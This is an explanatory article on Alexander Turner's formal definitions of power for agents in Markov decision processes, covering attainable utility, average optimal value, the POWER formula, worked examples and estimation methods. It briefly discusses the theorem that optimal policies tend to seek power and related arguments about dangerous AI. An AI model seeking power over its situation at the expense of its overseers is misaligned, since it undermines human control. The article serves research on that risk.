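# Attainable utility and average optimal value as definitions of power

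## Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Money helps with most of the things a person might want to do. It pays for a plane ticket, a lawyer or a year off to write a novel, and someone who has not yet decided between these is still better off with it. Being locked in a room hinders nearly all of them. In everyday speech, we say that money gives people power and confinement takes it away. A formal definition from research on the safety of artificial intelligence starts from the same observation. An agent (anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, an animal or a program) has power to the extent that it could achieve many different goals from its current situation.

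Alexander Turner developed the mathematical version while he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. His 2019 paper, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, treats power as the ability to accomplish goals in general. Turner credits the informal idea to Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), whose paper *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes power as a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Because power depends on an agent's position, what counts as a resource depends on the agent's surroundings, and the definition doesn't need a list of resources drawn up in advance. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post by Turner and Logan Riggs, gives the example of banknotes, which provide a great deal of control to someone who lives among people who accept them but would provide very little to someone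 living alone near Alpha Centauri.

Turner also notes that the Spanish *poder* and the French *pouvoir* each serve as both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able to". This is decent evidence that the ordinary concept of power includes ability. It is weaker evidence for the "many goals" part of the definition, since a person who can do only one thing is still able to do something.

Turner and Riggs place their account within what philosophers call the dispositional view of power, which they take from Sattarov's book *Power and Technology*. On this view, power is a capacity to bring about outcomes, and an agent can have that capacity without using it. A millionaire who never spends a penny still has the power that the money gives. This makes power easier to measure, because a description of the agent's situation and options is enough, without waiting to see what the agent does.

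Sattarov's wording limits the outcomes to "relevant social, political, or moral" ones, but Turner's formal version has no such limit. Any way of ranking states of the world can serve as a goal, and no second person has to be present, so a hermit with a well-stocked cabin has power in this sense even without power over anyone. Readers who think of power mainly as a relation between people will find this definition incomplete. Turner's 2019 paper speculates about agents that disempower others, but leaves the formal treatment of several agents to later work.

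### A small decision process

To turn "could achieve many goals" into a number, Turner models what the agent can do as a Markov decision process. This is the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where programs learn from numerical rewards. In a small example from his post with Riggs, an agent begins in a state called *start*, where it can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend.

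That makes five **states**: *start*, *wait*, *candy*, *chocolate* and *hug*. The **actions** are the agent's choices in each state, and the **transitions** determine where each action leads. In this example every action has one certain result, but in the general model a transition can be random, with a probability for each possible next state. *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are terminal states, which means that once the agent enters one, it stays there at every later step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In Pac-Man, the post's other illustration, the state is the whole game screen, and how the player reached that screen doesn't affect what can happen next.

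Nothing so far fixes what the agent wants. For that the model needs a **reward function**, a rule that gives each state a number. Suppose that *candy* is worth 0.6 per step, *chocolate* 0.9 and *hug* 0.3, while *start* and *wait* are worth nothing. The model also needs a **discount rate**, written γ (textbooks often call it the discount factor): a number between 0 and 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. An agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of

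R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function. A **policy** is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. The **optimal value** of a state is the highest total that any policy can earn from there, or the highest expected total where chance plays a part.

Take γ = 0.5 first. From *start*, going straight for the candy earns 0.6 in total, waiting for the chocolate earns 0.45, and waiting for the hug earns 0.15. The optimal value of *start* is 0.6, and the best policy eats the candy. With γ = 0.9 the three totals are 5.4, 7.29 and 2.43, so the optimal value is 7.29 and the best policy waits. The environment and the agent's tastes are the same in both cases; only its patience has changed. (The totals are larger at 0.9 because distant steps count for more.)

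Turner's main step is to remove the reward function, which specifies the agent's goal. His basic object is a "rewardless" process with only states, actions, transitions and a discount rate. He can then add one reward function after another and see how well an agent could do under each.

### Attainable utility

An agent's **attainable utility** for a goal is the value it could get for that goal, starting from its present state. If the agent plays optimally, this equals the optimal value. Textbooks normally compute optimal value for the goal the agent is pursuing, so the separate name is useful because it also covers goals the agent does not have. For example, a person who does not want to become a dentist still has some prospect of becoming one, and that prospect can improve or get worse.

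The candy example makes this concrete. Consider three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 in one terminal state and 0 everywhere else, and keep γ at 0.9. The attainable utilities are:

| Goal | From *start* | From *candy* | From *wait* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in *candy* | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Be in *chocolate* | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |
| Be in *hug* | 8.1 | 0 | 9 |

Each entry belongs to one goal and one state. Eating the candy raises the first goal's attainable utility from 9 to 10 and eliminates it for the other two. Waiting brings chocolate and hugs one step closer but puts candy permanently out of reach. Power, in Turner's sense, is a summary of a whole column, so an agent can gain a little attainable utility for its own goal while losing power, as it does by eating the candy.

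The term "attainable utility" is older than the definition of power. Turner introduced it in a 2018 post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, to measure how much an action changes the world from an agent's point of view. In that post, a goal's attainable utility is the expected utility over a fixed number of steps if the agent takes the best available action at each turn, averaging over the environment's possible responses. The goals score whole histories of actions and observations instead of single states, and the sum has no discounting. Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has now, and attainable utility to the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting optimally. A student with an empty bank account and a good degree may therefore have low utility but high attainable utility. Turner sets attainable utility at zero for an agent that has been shut down.

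Turner came to think that he had explained this badly. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), he began a new sequence of posts, *Reframing Impact*, in July of that year and continued it into 2020. His central claim is that some events seem like a big deal because they change how well we can get what we want, not because of how much they physically change the world. When the sea floods a forest, the deer become less likely to survive and the fish more likely. The same physical change matters in opposite ways to agents with different bodies and needs.

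Readers pushed back in the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of the early posts. One pointed out that learning a customer's destination changes everything about a taxi driver's next half hour, even though no address is better or worse than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but has not been affected in the sense he means, because the driver can still get what he wants equally well. Another commenter imagined the explosion of a distant planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out. This felt momentous to the commenter, even though nothing they value had gone up or down, but it did not feel momentous to Turner. Each side was reporting its own feelings, and Turner added only that the intuitions carried over for the twenty or so people to whom he showed the first part of the sequence. He also granted that the claim is tautological, and said that its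 purpose was to turn attention away from vases and other physical objects. The claim therefore has rather little support as a theory of human feeling. The formal quantity does not depend on it, since one can compute the table above without any view about what feels important.

Attainable utility should nearly equal ordinary expected utility for the goal that an agent is actually pursuing and expects to pursue well. The two differ for all the other goals, and those goals make attainable utility useful for defining power.

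### From single goals to power

The sequence also distinguishes events that matter to agents with particular goals from events that matter to agents in general. The theft of a stamp collection harms a collector, but an asteroid strike harms nearly everyone because it lowers attainable utility for almost any goal. The strike is therefore a loss of power, meaning the ability to achieve many goals.

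Turner came to this idea while working on a method that discourages an artificial agent from changing its attainable utility for a set of auxiliary goals. In his early experiments he generated those goals at random, yet the agents still avoided the kind of damage that people care about. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he recalled that he had no formal explanation for this, only the informal one that abilities tend to rise and fall together. For example, an agent that dies can no longer do either of two things, and an agent that becomes faster can probably do both better. He studied small Markov decision processes to find out what about the structure of the world makes abilities move together.

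That correlation also makes it useful to measure power with a single number. If every gain for one goal meant an equal loss for the others, all states would have the same average value. In the 2019 paper, Turner averages a state's optimal value over a probability distribution of reward functions. His measure, POWER, is a rescaled version of this average that excludes the reward of the present state. He and Riggs compare this to judging from behind a "veil of ignorance", since one rates the state before learning the agent's goal. Later versions of the paper are titled *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and list Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli as co-authors.

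### Having power and seeking it

Both of the paper's titles contain the word "seek", but whether agents seek power is a separate question from what power is and how much of it a particular state gives. The phrase "ability to achieve many goals" is meant to answer what power is. How much power a state gives can be calculated once someone has fixed the environment, the discount rate and the distribution of goals. Whether agents seek power is a question about behavior, which a good measure of power could leave open. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that brings this work together, Turner (2022) likewise defines power formally and then proves, as a further result, that optimal policies tend to seek it under certain conditions.

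The candy example shows that the best action for an agent's goal can reduce its power. An agent that wants only candy should go straight to *candy*, even though two of the three attainable utilities are zero there and it loses most of its power. Turner gives an example in which the best plan for most goals also passes up power. Someone can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot, and could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that spot too. The upgrade would add a little power, but for almost every destination, the best plan is to skip it and teleport immediately.

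In Turner and Riggs's definition, one action seeks POWER relative to another if the agent can expect more POWER after taking it. Because the definition compares individual actions, it can handle cases where an agent gains power and then gives it up. If a clown steals millions from organized crime and then burns the cash, he gains a lot of power with the theft and loses it by burning the money, and we don't need to decide whether he gained power overall. Ordinary consumers do something similar when they save money and later spend it.

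In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. He thinks that influential arguments about dangerous AI rely on an unjustified step from the first claim to the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This seems right, but it does not count against the measure, because the stolen money would still have given him power. His other objection is more relevant to the definition. An agent with a great deal of power in Turner's sense is well placed to reach its goals, whatever they are, but those goals might be to drink green tea or save the whales, so a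 high score is no evidence that anyone else is about to lose out.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his early post saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend). He argues that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. This is a serious objection to using theorems about optimal policies to predict how trained systems will behave. It is a much weaker objection to the measure of power, which uses a reward function only to represent a goal the agent might have had and does not assume that the agent learned from it.

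## Average optimal value: averaging over goals

We can turn a state's column in the candy table into a single number by deciding how likely each goal is and taking the weighted average. If the three goals are equally likely, the average is 8.4 for *start*, 6 for *wait* and about 3.3 for *candy*.

This number is the **average optimal value** of a state. Turner defines it as

V*_avg(s, γ) = E[V*_R(s, γ)], with R drawn from D.

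Here V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R. The **reward distribution** D gives the probability of each reward function, and E is the expected value, the average weighted by those probabilities. The ranking of states can depend on D. For example, if the goal is candy with probability 0.9, *candy* has a higher average optimal value than *start* (9 versus 8.91).

D represents the uncertainty of someone evaluating the state without knowing which goal the agent will have. The agent itself is not uncertain, since each term of the average describes an agent that knows its goal exactly and pursues it perfectly.

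### Learning the goal before choosing

To compute average optimal value, we find the best policy and its value for each reward function, then average those values. Averaging the reward functions first and solving the resulting problem once usually gives a lower number.

Suppose an agent is at *wait*, with γ = 0.9, and there are two equally likely goals. One gives a reward of 1 per step in *chocolate* and −1 in *hug*, and the other gives the reverse. An agent with either goal can get 9 by walking to the state with positive reward, so the average optimal value is 9. If we average the rewards first, the two goals cancel out and the reward is 0 in every state, so no policy can earn anything and *wait* has a value of 0.

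The shortcut goes wrong because it forces both goals to share one policy. When each goal can have its own policy, the average can't be lower than what the best shared policy earns, since each goal could always fall back on that one. The gap between the two numbers is what it is worth to know the goal before choosing. (An agent that has to move while it is still awaiting its task can't collect all of that.)

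### Visit distributions

The agent's options are the same whatever its reward function, so we can describe them without mentioning rewards. Solving the environment again for every reward function hides this useful fact.

A **visit distribution** lists how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. A visit at the present step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, a visit two steps later as γ², and so on. Where chance plays a part, each visit also counts in proportion to its probability. From *start*, with γ = 0.9, the agent has three options:

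| Route from *start* | *start* | *wait* | *candy* | *chocolate* | *hug* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the candy | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then chocolate | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Wait, then hug | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row adds up to 10 because all policies have the same total discounted time, 1/(1−γ), and differ only in how they divide it among states.

To get the value of a route for a particular goal, multiply each entry by that state's reward and add up the results. This is the dot product of two lists of numbers. With the rewards from the first version of the example (0.6 for candy, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.3 for a hug), the rows give 5.4, 7.29 and 2.43, which are the totals we found before. The optimal value is the largest of them. Writing F(s) for the set of visit distributions available at s, and **r** for the list of rewards,

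V*_R(s, γ) = max **f** · **r**, over all **f** in F(s).

Average optimal value is the expectation of this maximum. Turner and his co-authors note that the formula for a single reward function was already well known as the "dual formulation" of optimal value. The formula suits their purpose because it separates F(s), which depends on the environment and the discount rate, from **r**, whose probabilities are set by the reward distribution.

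### New options and redundant options

A new option can never lower average optimal value if the agent keeps all its old ones. Suppose someone builds a new door, which gives the agent one more visit distribution to choose from. For each goal, the maximum is now taken over a larger set, so it either rises or stays the same. The average over goals therefore can't fall either, whatever the reward distribution.

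In real life a new option can do harm. A longer menu takes longer to read, and a person trying to quit smoking may be better off without cigarettes in the house. The formula leaves out such cases because it assumes an agent that finds the best policy without spending time or effort and always follows it.

Some options add nothing. Imagine two rooms, where the agent can stay in whichever room it is in or cross to the other. With γ = 0.5, an agent in the left room has three visit distributions:

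- staying in the left room forever gives (2, 0),
- crossing over and staying in the right room gives (1, 1), and
- going back and forth forever gives (4/3, 2/3).

Going back and forth is never better than both alternatives, because its visit distribution is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, which makes its value a weighted average of theirs. Turner's paper compares this to choosing between chocolate and bananas. If each has a fixed reward, taking half of each is never strictly better than taking only the one with the higher reward.

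The paper calls a visit distribution **non-dominated** if it is strictly better than all the others for at least one reward function, and dominated otherwise. Removing the dominated ones doesn't change any optimal value, so it doesn't change the average either. If the definition counted ties, no visit distribution could ever be removed, because all policies earn the same total when every state has the same reward, which makes every visit distribution optimal for that reward function.

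A new non-dominated option raises the average as long as the reward distribution gives positive probability to the goals that favor it. This always holds if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For some reward function, the new option is strictly best. We can shrink all its rewards by the same factor and shift them by the same amount until they fit between 0 and 1. The new option is still strictly best, because every visit distribution has the same total, so the shift changes all the values equally. It also remains best if the rewards change by a tiny amount, so the agent gains something on a set of reward functions with positive probability.

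### Three states compared

This distribution is the usual test case, and it goes by the name uniform **IID** reward, short for "independent and identically distributed". Under it, some averages are easy to work out by hand. The 2021 version of Turner's paper does this for three states with progressively better options. The following names are only for convenience:

- *End* is a terminal state.
- At *home*, the agent can stay put or go out to *shop*, but the only way to go from *shop* is back home.
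- At *fork*, the agent chooses between *beach* and *cabin*, and then stays in the chosen place for good.

The largest of k independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages k/(k+1). A single draw therefore averages 1/2, the larger of two averages 2/3, and the largest of three averages 3/4. The draws can be pictured as k random points that cut a line of length 1 into k+1 gaps. By symmetry, each gap has an expected length of 1/(k+1). Only one gap lies above the largest point, so that point is at k/(k+1) on average. Integration gives the same result. The probability that all k draws are below v is v^k, so the largest draw has density k·v^(k-1), and its mean is the integral of k·v^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k+1).

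At *end*, the agent collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the average optimal value is

(1/2) · 1/(1−γ).

At *fork*, the agent collects the reward of *fork* itself once, which averages 1/2. From the next step on, it collects the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. This gives

1/2 + (2/3) · γ/(1−γ).

*Home* takes a little more thought. If *home* has the higher reward, the agent stays there. If *shop* has the higher reward, the best it can do is to alternate, since it can't remain at *shop*. In both cases the agent is at *home* on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and on the odd steps it is in whichever place is better. It therefore expects 1/2 on even steps and 2/3 on odd ones, for a total of

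(1/2 + (2/3)γ) / (1−γ²).

With γ = 0.9, the three averages are 5 for *end*, about 5.79 for *home* and 6.5 for *fork*. The order is the same at every discount rate between 0 and 1, because the expected rewards, step by step, are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 at *end*; 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 2/3 at *home*; and 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 at *fork*.

Alternating was useless in the two rooms, but the same itinerary is valuable at *home* because the agent can no longer settle in the second place. This is also why counting reachable states is a poor substitute for the average. From both *home* and *fork*, the agent can be in either of two places after one step, but the choice lasts only at *fork*.

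The formula k/(k+1) also implies that extra options soon add little. A second state where the agent can stay forever raises the expected reward per step by 1/6, but a tenth raises it by only 1/110. Someone with ten equally accessible careers gains very little from an eleventh if the rewards are uniformly distributed. The raw totals are awkward to compare across discount rates because they grow without limit as γ approaches 1 and include the present state's reward, which the agent can't influence. POWER therefore rescales them.

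### Exact calculation

Most states don't have such simple options. From *start* in the candy example, chocolate and hugs take one step longer to reach than candy, so we can't just use 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

With γ = 0.9, the time at *wait* makes up a tenth of the remaining discounted time on the waiting routes. The agent therefore compares the reward of *candy* with a mixture y, which is one tenth of the reward of *wait* plus nine tenths of the better of *chocolate* and *hug*. With probability y, the candy is worth less than y, so the agent waits and gets y. Otherwise it takes the candy, which is then worth (1+y)/2 on average. For a given y, the agent therefore gets (1+y²)/2 on average. The average of y² is about 0.468, so the agent averages about 0.734 per step after the first, slightly less than 3/4. The average optimal value of *start* is then 0.5 + 9 × 0.734,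 or about 7.11.

The general method divides the space of reward functions into regions, one for each non-dominated visit distribution. Each visit distribution is the best one within its region, and its value is a weighted sum of rewards. We integrate each weighted sum over its region, weighting by probability, and add up the results. The visit distributions are easy to write down in an environment without chance, because an agent with a fixed policy repeats its earlier steps once it returns to a state, so it always follows a path and then a loop. Turner and his co-authors published Mathematica code that finds the inequalities defining the regions.

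The method quickly becomes impractical. Twenty states with two actions each give more than a million policies, although many of them may lead to the same visit distribution. Each region is also a many-sided solid with as many dimensions as there are states, and integrals over such solids are hard to compute.

In his dissertation, Turner gives a shortcut for environments shaped like a tree. If the branches leading out of a state have independent rewards, the probability that *every* branch is worth at most v is the product of the probabilities for the separate branches. One can therefore work out each branch separately and multiply, starting from the ends of the tree. The calculation for *start* was a small case of this. The shortcut fails when two branches lead to the same state, because the reward there affects the value of both. Turner conjectures that an efficient exact method exists for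 POWER in general, but he doesn't prove it.

### Sampling goals

An approximate answer is much easier to get by sampling many reward functions at random, calculating the optimal values for each, and averaging the results. The standard way to calculate the optimal values is **value iteration**. It starts with a guess for the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the best expected value one step ahead, until the values barely change. Each run gives the optimal values of all states for one reward function, so the same sample of reward functions can be used for every state. Sharing the sample also makes comparisons between states more reliable, because a sample with unusually high rewards tends to raise all the averages together.

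Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many goals to sample. The inequality bounds the probability that the average of independent, bounded draws differs from the true mean by a given amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the value is rescaled to the same range, the probability of an error of ε or more with n sampled goals is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For 95 percent confidence, about 740 goals are enough to keep the error below 0.05, and about 18,400 to keep it below 0.01. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 on the rescaled value is an error of 0.09 on the original scale.

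The number of sampled goals needed doesn't depend on how many states the environment has. In October 2022, Gladstone AI, a company that studies risks from AI, released POWERplay, a research toolchain that estimates the POWER of states in a Markov decision process. It comes with finished experimental results, and the company hoped that a graduate student with some Python experience could start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

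Most of the computation goes into solving the environment for each goal. Value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, but the number of states can be enormous. If a warehouse has ten crates, and each crate can be in any of a hundred places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements (ignoring that two crates can't share a place). No computer can store a table of that size, let alone fill it in 18,400 times. Farsighted agents also require more computation: reducing the error in the initial guess a hundredfold takes about 44 rounds of value iteration at γ = 0.9 and about 460 at γ = 0.99. All of this assumes that the transitions are known, which they aren't in most real environments.

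### Estimating many goals at once

Much of this work is repeated, since the agent's options are the same for every goal. If we could store the non-dominated visit distributions once, each new goal would take only a few dot products. Turner's paper suggests this as a way to speed up the calculation for multiple reward functions. In a large environment the list is too long to store, but a neural network might learn to approximate it.

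Something close to this already exists, called zero-shot reinforcement learning. Researchers train a system in an environment without giving it any particular goal, then give it a reward function and expect a good policy with little or no further computation. The trained systems are often called behavior foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common type based on the "successor measure", which gives the expected discounted time that a policy spends in any given set of states. It is a form of visit distribution that also works when there are too many states to list.

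A model of this type describes each state by a list of numbers called features, and represents a goal by a vector z whose dot product with a state's features approximates the state's reward. A linear regression on the rewards of a sample of states gives z. A network then takes z and returns the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy suited to that goal, and the dot product of those totals with z estimates the optimal value. This is the same method as in the candy table, but with a few learned features in place of the columns for individual states. One could estimate average optimal value by drawing thousands of reward functions, fitting a z to each and averaging the estimates, without solving the environment again.

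*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 theorem by Touati and Ollivier about "forward-backward representations", which split the successor measure into two learned parts. If the split is exact, the representation recovers the optimal values for any bounded reward function. With a limited number of features, the guarantee covers fewer reward functions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) states it for reward functions that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce exactly.

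Uniform IID reward is about the worst case for that condition. In a world with a thousand states, it gives each state an unrelated reward, and a hundred features have practically no chance of matching all thousand. On average, the best fit would capture only about a tenth of the variation in reward across states. Uniform IID reward makes hand calculation easy, but it is a bad match for these methods, which should do much better on goals that vary smoothly, such as "be near the door".

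A good fit to the rewards doesn't guarantee a good policy either. Ordinary regression minimizes error across all states, but the optimal policy may depend mostly on a few states with very high rewards. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fit can be inaccurate at those high rewards, which leads the model to retrieve a suboptimal policy, and proposes a way to correct the goal vector. If one estimated average optimal value by running the retrieved policies and recording what they earned, such errors would make the estimate too low, apart from sampling noise, because no policy can beat the optimal one. The network's own predictions of value could be too high or too low.

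*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) comes closest to the definition. It trains an agent for the best expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks, and the agent knows the full reward function before it acts. Average optimal value also assumes the goal is known before acting, so a perfect agent's expected score from a given state would equal that state's average optimal value. The paper notes, however, that the distributions for which the best features can be computed may not favor the features one would hope to learn.

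All of these systems are designed to produce behavior, and a model that is good enough for that could still estimate average optimal value poorly. If it handles goals in one part of the environment better than in another, it will underrate the states that lead to the part it handles worse, and its ranking of states may be wrong even when its average error is small. Before relying on such a model in a warehouse, one would want to check that it ranks states correctly in an environment small enough for value iteration.

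## Normalization and the POWER formula

Average optimal value includes the present state's reward, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and his co-authors designed POWER to correct both defects.

The present reward distorts the measure most when the agent is impatient. At *end*, the terminal state from the last example, it makes up 1−γ of the average optimal value, which is a tenth when γ = 0.9 and nine tenths when γ = 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the averages for *end*, *home* and *fork* are about 0.556, 0.572 and 0.574, nearly the same even though the positions are very different. When the agent is patient, the bigger problem is that the average grows with γ. At *end*, where the agent has no options, the average is 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999.

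**POWER** removes the present reward and rescales what is left:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

### Where each term comes from

For a single reward function R, subtracting R(s) from the optimal value leaves only the future:

V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward the agent expects at the next step under the best policy for R, r₂ the reward at the step after that, and so on. Dividing by γ undoes one step of discounting, so that the next reward counts in full. The weights are now 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ makes them add up to 1, which turns the total into a weighted average. The expectation then averages over goals.

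POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent could expect from the next step on if it learned its goal now and pursued it perfectly. Earlier steps have more weight in this average. With γ = 0.9, the next step has a weight of 0.1, the one after it has 0.09, and the first seven steps together have slightly more than half the total weight. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

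Dividing by γ makes the weights add up to 1. Without it they would add up to γ, and *end* would score 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5, even though the agent there gets an average reward of 1/2 per step whatever the value of γ.

The subtraction removes only the current step's reward. If the agent stays in the same state, it keeps collecting that state's reward, and POWER includes those later rewards. But if the agent has to leave at once, the current state drops out entirely. A cell and a ballroom that both open onto the same street have the same POWER if the agent must step outside next, however unpleasant the cell is.

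We can now convert the three averages from before. For *end*, subtracting the mean present reward of 1/2 leaves (1/2) · γ/(1−γ), so its POWER is 1/2. For *fork*, it leaves (2/3) · γ/(1−γ), so its POWER is 2/3. For *home*, it leaves

((2/3)γ + (1/2)γ²) / (1−γ²).

Since 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1+γ).

This is a weighted average of 2/3 and 1/2. The odd steps, when the agent gets the better of two places, have weights that add up to 1/(1+γ).

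| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *end* | 5 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| *home* | 5.79 | 58.29 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| *fork* | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

### The upper bound

No agent can do better than to spend every future step in the state with the highest reward, so POWER can't exceed the expected value of that reward. An agent reaches this bound if it can get to any state with certainty in one step and then stay there. In his dissertation, Turner proves that this condition is also necessary when reward is continuous and IID and γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

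With uniform rewards and n states, POWER is at most n/(n+1). The world of *fork*, *beach* and *cabin* has three states, so the bound is 3/4. The POWER of *fork* is only 2/3 because the agent can't stay there. If it could, it would be able to choose freely among all three states, and the POWER of *fork* would be 3/4.

*Beach* and *cabin* could still be states the agent can never leave. The agent knows its goal from the start and the goal never changes, so it needs to move only once. A single irrevocable choice among all possible states therefore gives the agent as much POWER as lifelong freedom to move between them. This result is strange for anyone who expects to change their mind. Most people would give up something to keep the freedom to move again, but that freedom doesn't increase POWER.

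### Continuity and reversible moves

As γ rises, the best policy for a given goal can change abruptly, but the optimal value doesn't jump. In the first version of the candy example, the agent switches from eating the candy to waiting for chocolate at γ = 2/3, where both plans are worth exactly 1.8. Turner and his co-authors prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in γ as long as rewards are bounded. This means that POWER is continuous and that there is a maximum rate at which it can change as γ changes.

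The formula fails at γ = 0, where it divides by zero, and usually at γ = 1, where the optimal value is typically infinite. POWER approaches a finite limit in both cases, so it can be extended continuously by using those limits as its values. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) includes these limits in the definition, so POWER is defined for every γ from 0 to 1.

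Another property concerns moves that the agent can undo. Suppose that two states are each one certain step away from the other. From the worse of the two, the agent can go to the better one and then do whatever is best from there. This costs it one step at most, and that step has a weight of 1−γ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states can therefore differ by no more than 1−γ. (The 2019 version of the paper had a slightly looser bound, (1−γ)/γ.)

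*Home* and *shop* are such a pair. At γ = 0.9 the bound on the gap is 0.1, but the actual gap is much smaller, with a POWER of 0.579 for *shop* and 0.588 for *home*. More generally, if an agent can get from either state to the other with certainty in k steps, the gap is at most 1−γ^k, which for ten steps at γ = 0.99 is just under 0.1. For a patient agent, then, large differences in POWER come from moves that are slow or impossible to reverse.

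### An agent with no choices

The 2019 paper says in its introduction that a deactivated agent "has no power". Yet a terminal state that represents deactivation has POWER 1/2 under uniform IID reward, the same as *end*. Turner set the value of shutdown to zero in his earlier work on attainable utility, but the POWER formula does not.

Under IID reward, every state has the same expected reward, so an agent following any fixed policy can expect the mean reward at each step. An agent that can adapt its policy to its goal can expect at least as much, so the mean is the lowest possible POWER. In Turner's dissertation, a state with continuous IID reward and γ between 0 and 1 has this minimum POWER only if the agent has no choice there, meaning that only one visit distribution is available.

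Even a slight choice raises POWER. Suppose an agent can choose which of two rooms to enter first, but must then alternate between them forever. It gets the better room on odd steps and the worse one on even steps. The better of two uniform draws averages 2/3 and the worse averages 1/3, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ), or about 0.509 at γ = 0.9.

Ratios of POWER scores are not meaningful, because their zero point is a convention, as it is for temperatures in Celsius. *Fork* scores 2/3 and *end* scores 1/2, but this doesn't mean that *fork* has a third more power. If we multiply all rewards by a positive number m and add b, POWER changes in the same way. With rewards between −1 and 1, *end* would score 0 and *fork* 1/3, although the options would be the same. We can compare differences in POWER. At γ = 0.9, *fork*'s lead over *end* is 1.9 times *home*'s lead over *end* on any of these scales.

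Under IID reward, subtracting the mean reward from POWER leaves a fairly good measure of control. An agent that had to choose before learning its goal would expect the mean reward whatever it did, so the remainder is the gain per step from knowing the goal first. This doesn't work with other reward distributions. Someone locked in a train carriage bound for a place that suits most goals has no choices but still has above-average prospects. POWER includes those prospects, so the remainder is positive even though the person has no control.

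A more careful correction would subtract the most that a single policy could earn on average across all goals. That gives zero to the passenger, but it also gives zero to an agent that can choose between gold and gravel when every goal favors gold, because the agent gains nothing from learning its goal. Being able to take the gold is surely some kind of power. It seems better to leave POWER as it is, as a measure of how well an agent can expect to do if it acts optimally, which depends only partly on how much it controls.

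### When the two measures rank states differently

At a fixed discount rate, the factor (1−γ)/γ is positive and the same for every state, so multiplying by it doesn't change how states are ranked. Subtracting each state's mean reward can change the ranking, but if the mean is the same in every state, average optimal value and POWER rank all states identically. The 2019 paper assumed IID reward, which makes the means equal, and noted that the two rankings always agree. The later version allows any bounded reward distribution, so the rankings can differ.

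Take γ = 0.5 and two states without any choices:

- A has a mean reward of 1 and leads to a terminal state with a mean reward of 0.5.
- B has a mean reward of 0 and leads to a terminal state with a mean reward of 0.6.

At this discount rate, the rewards after the present step have a total weight of 1. The average optimal value is therefore 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for A and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 for B. The POWER of A is 0.5 and that of B is 0.6, so B has more POWER even though A has the higher average optimal value.

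Rearranging the definition shows when this can happen:

average optimal value = mean present reward + (γ/(1−γ)) · POWER.

A is ahead by 1 in the first term and behind by 0.1 in POWER, which is multiplied by γ/(1−γ). This factor is 1 at γ = 0.5 and reaches 10 at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Above that discount rate, B leads in both POWER and average optimal value, because a sufficiently patient agent gains more from B's permanent advantage than from A's single step of extra reward.

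The present reward matters when we compare how good two states are to be in, but not when we measure what the agent can still achieve, because a reward the agent is already receiving gives it no power over the future. Neither A nor B involves a choice, however, so in this example POWER is higher for the state with the better future but does not measure control.

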